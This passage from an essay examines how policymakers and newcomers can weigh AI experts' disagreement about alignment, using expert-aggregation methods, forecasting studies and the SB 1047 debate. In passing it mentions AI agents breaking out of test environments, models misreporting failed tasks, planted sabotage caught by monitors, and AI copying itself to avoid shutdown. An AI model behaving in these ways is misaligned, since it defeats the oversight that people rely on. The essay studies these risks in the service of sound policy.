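independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four voices count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6.

| Four scientists say "hard" | Count as | Odds multiply by | Listener's belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 voices | 5.1 | 84% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.6 voices | 1.9 | 66% |
| Copies of one opinion | 1 voice | 1.5 | 60% |

For these figures, we assumed that the four scientists are equally reliable, that every pair is equally correlated once we fix whether alignment is hard, and that nobody picked the four for their answers. The rule comes from averaging measurements with partly shared errors, so it is only approximate for yes-or-no statements. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all four took their opinion from a common source, and that they otherwise formed their opinions separately. The correlation is still 0.5, but the exact answer is 63%.

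Under this rule, a long list of names adds little evidence. As n grows, the number of effective voices approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand scientists count for no more than two, which brings the listener's confidence to 69%. More than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but many of them had read the same arguments and knew the same people. The statement was also about priorities, so someone could sign it without thinking alignment is hard.

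A two-to-one majority is even weaker evidence. If Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were independent and equally reliable, LeCun's opinion would cancel one of the others and leave the listener at 60%. If Hinton's and Bengio's opinions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with LeCun's, the two count as 1.33 independent opinions against 1, and the listener ends at 53%. All three have worked together and learned from the same successes, so no two are fully independent. Nobody has measured these correlations, but ignoring them means assuming they are zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

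### Is alignment a cognitive island?

These checks work poorly in a field where only experts can recognise other experts. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls such a field a cognitive island and gives two conditions for one:

- The field is subtle, meaning that it has no test of skill whose result an outsider can read. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, but most people can't tell a good proof in number theory from nonsense.
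- The field is isolated, meaning that no other field with a readable test depends on it. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anybody can see whether a reactor works.

Nguyen's most plausible examples of cognitive islands are morality and art. Alignment is only partly like them, because users can see for themselves whether a chatbot does what they ask. Chatbots do so partly because of RLHF, which gives an outsider some reason to trust Christiano, who developed the method, on how to train present models. An outsider can also understand a report that an agent broke out of its test environment.

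None of this tests anyone's judgment about systems far more capable than people. Today's AI products would work just as well whether Hinton or LeCun is right about superintelligence. On that question, alignment is at least what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, a field whose tests and links exist but are too obscure to help outsiders much. One of his examples is high finance before the mortgage crash. The crash gave outsiders a test they could understand, but too late to be useful. Number theory is a better precedent, because computers can now check proofs that outsiders can't follow.

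Islands are dangerous because people use their own judgment to choose whom to trust. Suppose a reader finds Hinton's argument about subgoals convincing. She then decides that Bengio is a clear thinker because he explains the same idea better than she could, and she comes to trust Christiano in the same way. She becomes more certain with each step. Another reader starts from LeCun's remark about leaky sandboxes and becomes just as certain of the opposite. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Neither reader has been lazy or dishonest, but if a reader's starting point was wrong, nothing they encounter will correct it.

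The two readers couldn't settle their disagreement by appointing a panel either. One would object that machine-learning professors hadn't studied alignment, and the other that safety researchers had made up their minds in advance. Giving every source equal influence isn't a reliable solution. In computer simulations that Nguyen describes, it led people to the truth only if confidence correlated with being right, and there is little reason to expect that on alignment.

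### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

If each side mainly misunderstands the other, long conversations should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

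The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, argued online and held video calls in pairs, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

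| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
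| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The two groups' estimates of its likelihood hardly converged, and debate explains little of the change that did occur. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

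Both groups could list the other's best arguments accurately, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics are calm only because they haven't heard the case for worry, but it is limited, since there were only 22 people and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. For each of 33 cruxes, they estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Questions about AI's effects on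 the economy, which people often argue about, mattered much less.

The 5% is less discouraging than it sounds, because it is low partly for arithmetical reasons. When both sides agree on how likely an event is, neither can expect it to bring them closer on average (unless it would reverse which of them is more worried). Suppose both sides think there is a 20% chance that METR finds these abilities. A worrier at 25% would go to 45% if it did and 20% if it didn't, while a sceptic at 0.1% would go to 0.3% or 0.05%. The average gap afterwards would be 0.2 × 44.7 + 0.8 × 19.95 = 24.9 percentage points, the same as before. So a question can be very important to both sides and still score badly as a way of closing the gap.

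The longer-term answers explain more of the disagreement. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they gave fairly similar estimates of how likely very bad outcomes were within a thousand years, though that question also covered outcomes much milder than extinction. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would take over from people and whether it could kill everyone. They also disagreed about how well society would respond and how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, which is the question closest to alignment difficulty.

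These differences reflected more general habits of thought. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Neither starting point is silly, and no fact about neural networks would settle which is better. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views, and asking them again after the break-ins of 2026 would be a good test of that. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, which is one way that opinions within a group become correlated.

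### Is disagreement itself a warning?

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine will behave. They suggest that nearly every Manhattan Project scientist would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic, whereas the three Turing laureates are split two to one.

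Yudkowsky and Soares admit that disagreement among eminent scientists doesn't prove their thesis, and that a field's immaturity is usually a sign of safety. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter couldn't have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies can train more and more capable systems without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists growing ever larger bombs while still disputing the principles behind them.

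The dispute about AI is more like Szilard's with Fermi in early 1939, six years before physicists built the bomb. The Manhattan Project is an odd comparison, because its scientists were judging a weapon they already understood. The 1939 dispute supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, since it shows that experts can still disagree about a danger shortly before it becomes real.

But young fields also argue about dangers that turn out to be small. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that moved genes between organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. Others thought the fear was exaggerated. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar and agreed on safety rules. The US government relaxed these within a few years, as the experiments proved much safer than many had feared. The precautions may have helped, but the disagreement hadn't been a sign of disaster.

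How much disagreement should worry us depends on how often it occurs in new fields that prove dangerous compared with those that prove harmless. Suppose experts disagree about the danger in 80% of the dangerous fields and 70% of the harmless ones. Their disagreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.14, which would raise a listener's probability that a field is dangerous from 50% to 53%. Nobody has collected the real figures, and a list of famous cases would over-represent the disasters.

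The argument is stronger against reassurances like LeCun's comparison of AI to jets, which are safe because engineers know what standards to apply. Aircraft engineers disagree about many things, but the most distinguished of them agree that people know how to keep a plane under control, while eminent AI scientists disagree about whether anybody knows how to control AI.

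## How policymakers and newcomers can use such statements

Governments have to make decisions about AI while Hinton, Bengio and LeCun still disagree. Officials are better placed than newspaper readers to judge such statements, because they can choose their advisers, decide what to ask them and check some of the answers. Newcomers to the field can do much less of this, but they can avoid spreading each other's mistakes.

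### Weighting experts by test scores

In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to combine experts' opinions that ignores rank. In his classical model, experts earn their influence by answering test questions. Scientists relied on it during the long eruption of a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and the World Health Organization used it to study food-borne disease. It has five steps:

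1. The organisers write the questions they want answered, precisely enough that an experiment could settle each one in principle.
2. They add a dozen or so test questions from the same field, to which they know the answers and the experts don't.
3. For every question, each expert gives a range and a middle value. The truth should have a 5% chance of lying below the range, a 5% chance of lying above it, and an even chance of being on either side of the middle value.
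4. The organisers use the test questions to score each expert for calibration and for informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrower.
5. They multiply the two scores, weight each expert in proportion to the result, and combine the answers to the real questions.

In one case, the organisers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in the United States in 2016. The answer was 200. A specialist in food poisoning probably wouldn't know that number but should be able to make a reasonable estimate.

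An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four zones, and the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, miss this pattern by at least as much. Here is an invented panel after ten test questions:

| Expert | Truths in each zone | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
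|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 | 66% |
| Vague | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 33% |
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.004 | under 1% |

The vague expert's ranges are about twice as wide as the careful expert's, which halves the vague expert's weight. The overconfident expert's ranges are the narrowest, but they missed the truth six times out of ten. Because the scores are multiplied, their precision can't make up for those misses.

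Winning a prize does not change the weight given to an expert's judgment. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), weights based on citations did about as well as equal weights, and in a few studies the experts whom their peers ranked higher performed worse. That result counts more against relying on status than the weak link between status and performance that Burgman and colleagues found.

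Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration. The researchers weighted each expert's forecasts by performance on 80% of a study's test questions, then scored the combined forecast on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weighting winning at least 42 times would be about two in ten million.

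They also checked whether the good experts had just been lucky. For each study they made 1,000 imaginary panels by shuffling the answers to every question among the experts. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

Cooke was testing his own method here, and most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, rather than from the weights. Averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecasts, and 1.46 times as large as those of forecasts that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. The weights therefore added only about 13%. The weighted forecasts were also slightly less well calibrated on the held-back questions, and did better overall because they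 were more precise.

To combine ranges properly, organisers have to average the probabilities, not the ends of the ranges. If one adviser thinks superhuman AI is 2 to 4 years away and another thinks 30 to 50, averaging the ends gives 16 to 27 years, which both consider very unlikely. A minister who wants a single range from a divided panel could easily make this mistake.

### Test questions for alignment

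People consult experts when data are missing, and *Expert Elicitation* points out that the missing data also make the experts' judgments hard to check. Test questions solve this problem only if they resemble the real questions.

AI companies have plenty of unpublished results that could supply test questions about alignment. The organisers could ask how often an unreleased model misreports a failed task, how much a particular fix reduces this in the next model, or what share of planted sabotage a monitoring system catches. Hinton, LeCun, Leike and some little-known engineers could answer the same dozen questions, provided they hadn't already seen the results. A government would need access to the companies' data and somebody who understood it well enough to pick good questions. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as fairly demanding even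 in ordinary use.

A dozen questions may also be too few. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and his colleagues left out three questions at a time. For seven of the experts, the weight each received ranged from none to all of the total, depending on which three questions were left out.

The ice-sheet experts were also judging something nobody had seen, so the lack of precedent doesn't rule the method out. But a capable AI system might behave differently when measured, which ice doesn't. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, there was also almost no link between accuracy on short-term questions and concern about long-term risks. A government could therefore use test scores to decide whose forecasts to trust for the next model or two, but they would give it little basis for choosing between Hinton and LeCun on superintelligence. It would at least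 find out which advisers give ranges that are far too narrow.

### What governments have now

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a shared source of scientific advice on AI. World leaders asked for it at a summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts helped with the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out in February. They included a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Hinton was a senior adviser, and so was Dietterich, who had declined to take Grace and colleagues' survey.

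Bengio and colleagues split the question of loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it, into three: whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them where the systems have the opportunity. They report that experts disagree on all three, but they don't give a probability for loss of control, and nobody scored the experts or weighted their opinions. Policymakers can do more with these three questions than with a single figure, since the answer to the third depends partly on their own decisions.

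Bengio, the chair, has well-known views, and the list of promising research includes building systems that predict without acting, which his own institute does. But many reviewers had the chance to object, and the text doesn't rely on his reputation or recommend any policy. A bigger weakness is its age, since it covers evidence published before December 2025. It concludes that current systems can't yet cause a loss of control. It puts the programming tasks that agents complete reliably at about half an hour of human work, but METR's figure had passed three hours by May.

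A second assessment, the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026), warns that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Both bodies describe the same dilemma, that governments which wait for solid evidence may act too late. Bengio also helped launch the UN assessment, so governments shouldn't count the two as independent.

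Neither body is a substitute for a forecast, which governments can get from LEAP, the expert panel. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

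| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A median gives every expert the same weight, whatever their record. The figures also combine the risk from misaligned AI with the risk from AI that people use as a weapon, so they don't measure alignment difficulty. Nor can a government conclude that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. If a war or a financial crash were the reason for slow progress, for example, it would also affect the risk in other ways.

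Estimates also depend on the size of the catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. The MIT experts were presumably counting much smaller disasters than the one LEAP puts at 1% by 2030, which would explain why their figures are so much higher. A minister who quotes either figure should say how many deaths it refers to.

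Ordinary forecasts will soon be easy to get. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, but that researchers still have to find out how well this holds for less standard ones, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Policymakers mostly need answers to the less standard questions, because they want to know what a law would change.

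### Famous names on both sides of a bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to test whether models costing more than $100 million to train could cause critical harm, and to put safeguards in place. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whom journalists call the "godmother of AI", opposed it, as did LeCun. Companies were split too. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic as a cautious supporter. OpenAI's chief strategy officer warned that the bill would drive engineers out of the state, according to Michigan Public (2024).

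Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model while ignoring whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He promised a working group on better rules, with Li among its leaders. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reports that this further annoyed the bill's supporters, who pointed out that she had her own AI company.

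A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The famous names seem to have mattered little to the outcome. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* called Hinton and Bengio the two most cited AI researchers of all time, but the governor could also point to an eminent scientist, Li. Neither Hinton nor Li is an expert on regulation. The governor's stated reason for the veto concerned which models a law should cover, and people could argue about that without knowing how hard alignment is. California eventually got a law even though the scientists still disagreed.

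### When a decision doesn't depend on the dispute

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would halve a loss of 20. It saves 10 if the loss was going to happen, so it is worth taking if

probability of the loss × 10 > 1

which means a probability above 10%. An adviser who thinks the chance is 15% expects the precaution to save 1.5, and one who thinks it is 60% expects it to save 6. Both should support it, and the minister doesn't have to find out which of them is right.

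In general, if a precaution costs c and removes a fraction r of a loss L, the threshold is c/(r × L). Delaying a useful technology also has a cost, since patients wait longer for treatments and companies lose business to competitors abroad. Adding this to c raises the threshold:

| Total cost, including delay | Threshold | Adviser at 15% | Adviser at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Act | Act |
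| 2 | 20% | Don't act | Act |
| 4 | 40% | Don't act | Act |
| 7 | 70% | Don't act | Don't act |

The dispute matters only in the second and third rows, where a government can calculate how much settling it would be worth. In the third row, if the minister thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, the average probability is 37.5%. That is just below the threshold, so the minister does nothing and expects to lose 7.5. If research could show beforehand which adviser was right, the minister would take the precaution only when the chance was 60%. The expected loss would then be half of 3 plus half of 10, or 6.5, so the research is worth up to 1. In the first row it would be worth nothing, because both advisers recommend the same action.

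The decision is harder when advisers disagree about r, the share of the loss that a precaution removes. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible may also think that mandatory testing would hardly help. If the adviser who puts the chance of disaster at 60% believes the precaution removes only 5% of the loss, then by their estimate it saves 0.6 and costs 1. They would then reject a measure that the calmer adviser supports, probably because they want something much stronger. So ministers should ask each adviser how much a measure would help as well as how likely disaster is.

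The method also breaks down for extreme losses. If extinction counts as a loss of 20,000, the same precaution is worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%, and nobody can reliably tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. The formula then justifies almost any measure that might help, including contradictory ones, such as slowing AI down to make it safer and speeding it up to prevent pandemics. It works best for measures that impose a modest burden, such as incident reports and outside testing, where the case doesn't depend on assigning a value to everyone's death. A long pause in AI development imposes a far greater burden, and there the scientists' disagreement does matter.

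### Whom newcomers copy

Newcomers to a subject often learn by copying people whom others already respect. *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) describes an experiment in which 397 people, in groups of about ten, took a quiz on geography, art, languages and estimating weights. On each question they could answer for themselves or copy another member of the group. In the first round, people who wanted to copy saw the others' scores on that topic. In the second round, they saw only how often others had been copied, the experiment's measure of prestige, and could choose which kind of prestige to look at.

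| Choice offered | Preferred | Estimated share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige in the same topic or in a different one | Same topic | 95% |
| Prestige in the same topic or overall | Same topic | 94% |
| Prestige overall or in a different topic | Overall | 92% |
| Prestige in a different topic or a random ID number | Different topic | 89% |

People clearly preferred prestige from the right field, but they used prestige from the wrong field when they had nothing better. They copied on 7% of questions when the only alternative was a random number, compared with 14 to 20% in the other conditions. This was fairly sensible, since people who did well on one topic tended to do somewhat better on the others.

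People taking the quiz could easily recognise the right field, because each topic had a label and everyone had tried all four. Brand and colleagues suggest that somebody unfamiliar with science might treat a physicist and a biologist as the same kind of expert. A newcomer to AI can probably see that Hawking worked in a different field. Seeing that Hinton's prize-winning work and alignment are different topics is much harder, because newspapers call both "AI".

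Prestige in the quiz also started from real scores, which may not be the case outside the laboratory. Brand and colleagues cite a study of Tsimane villagers in Bolivia in which a man's prestige was associated with holding a formal position but not with his knowledge of medicinal plants. They found a similar pattern in volunteer groups in Cornwall, where prestige was associated with being the captain or secretary but not with quiz scores.

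Some evidence also suggests that prestige helps spread answers more than arguments. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2020), in *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments*, found no effect of a source's prestige when people passed new arguments along a chain online. If that holds more widely, Hinton's fame would help spread his estimate of 10 to 20% but not his reasons for it.

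### Cascades, impressions and beliefs

Copying can lead a whole group to the wrong answer even if everyone in it is reasonable. Suppose newcomers announce one after another whether they think alignment is hard. Each has a private impression that is right 60% of the time, and each hears everyone who spoke before. If the first two agree, the third should agree with them even if their own impression is the opposite, because two impressions outweigh one. The third person's answer therefore doesn't reveal their impression, so the fourth is in the same position, as is everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade.

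If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The chance that a pair are both right is 0.36, and that both are wrong 0.16, so the group eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 31%

If 101 people wrote down their impressions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But however long the cascade gets, it contains no more evidence than the two people who started it had, so one good experiment should be enough to overturn it. A newcomer who sees a thousand people agreeing is unlikely to realise this.

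Real debates aren't this bad, because people give reasons and degrees of confidence as well as verdicts. Newcomers can still help by stating the two numbers Lewis recommends: their own impression and the belief they reach after deferring. A student might say, "My impression is 30%, but people who know more give higher numbers, so I believe 50%." Listeners should then count only the 30%.

The separation is never complete. A student whose first reading on alignment was an interview with Hinton doesn't have an impression independent of his. People may also be careless with impressions, since they can later say they didn't really believe them. But listeners still learn more from a partly independent estimate than from one that repeats the consensus.

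### Deferring in action

Suppose the student has studied alignment for a month and now thinks it is easy, while most of the specialists she has read think it is hard. She could keep arguing for her impression and looking for its flaws, but choose her courses and donations as if the specialists were right. First impressions change quickly, and a career decision may be harder to undo. If she is wrong about something that affects other people, they suffer for it too. She doesn't have to defer forever, because she is still studying the arguments.

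One objection to deferring is that a newcomer still has to pick which specialists to follow, and Leike and Harms would send her in different directions. She may also do poor work on a project whose premise she doesn't accept. And if she never acts on her own judgment, she won't get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary to develop good judgment.

Deference can also be bad for the field when it is sensible for each person in it. Suppose there are two approaches to alignment, exactly one of which can work, and experts give the first a 60% chance of being the right one. A hundred new researchers are choosing between them, and each researcher on the right approach has a 2% chance of solving the problem. If all of them follow the experts and choose the first approach, the chance that somebody succeeds is

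0.6 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 52%

If 60 choose the first and 40 choose the second, it rises to

0.6 × (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) ≈ 64%

A newcomer who disagrees with the experts about which research is promising may help most by acting on that disagreement. If she is wrong, she would lose a few years of her own work. Deference makes more sense when a mistake would harm people who had no say in the decision, for example if she were deciding whether to release a model that specialists consider dangerous.

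### Reading one statement

Wiener's press release about the veto includes a statement by Hinton supporting SB 1047. Hinton says that when he was training early neural networks forty years ago, nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He calls the risks "very real", describes the bill as "a very sensible approach" and asks for "legislation with real teeth".

Hinton's statement doesn't mention alignment. It doesn't specify which risks he means, how likely they are or when they might arrive, and the bill was as much about cyberattacks and biological weapons as about AI acting on its own. Someone who thought alignment was easy could have made the same statement. Suppose there was a 95% chance that Hinton would support the bill if alignment is hard and an 85% chance if it isn't. A reader who was 50% confident that alignment is hard should then move to about 53%.

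Even that is too much for a reader who already knew his views. By September 2024 he had been warning about AI for more than a year, so the statement repeats a known opinion. It was published by the bill's author, who had an incentive to quote eminent supporters and no reason to quote Li. The same release mentions that Bengio agrees, but the two men had been making related arguments in public since 2023.

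Hinton is an expert on one subject in the statement, the history of neural networks. His admission that he didn't foresee their progress is believable, partly because it doesn't flatter him. The admission is a good reason to consider a wide range of outcomes, including some in which his warnings turn out to be wrong.

To judge whether the bill was sensible, a legislator needed to know how often the required tests would catch a dangerous model, what they would cost, and whether developers would leave the state. Hinton's statement contains no evidence on any of these, and someone who had spent a few years testing models or enforcing safety rules would have been a better person to ask.
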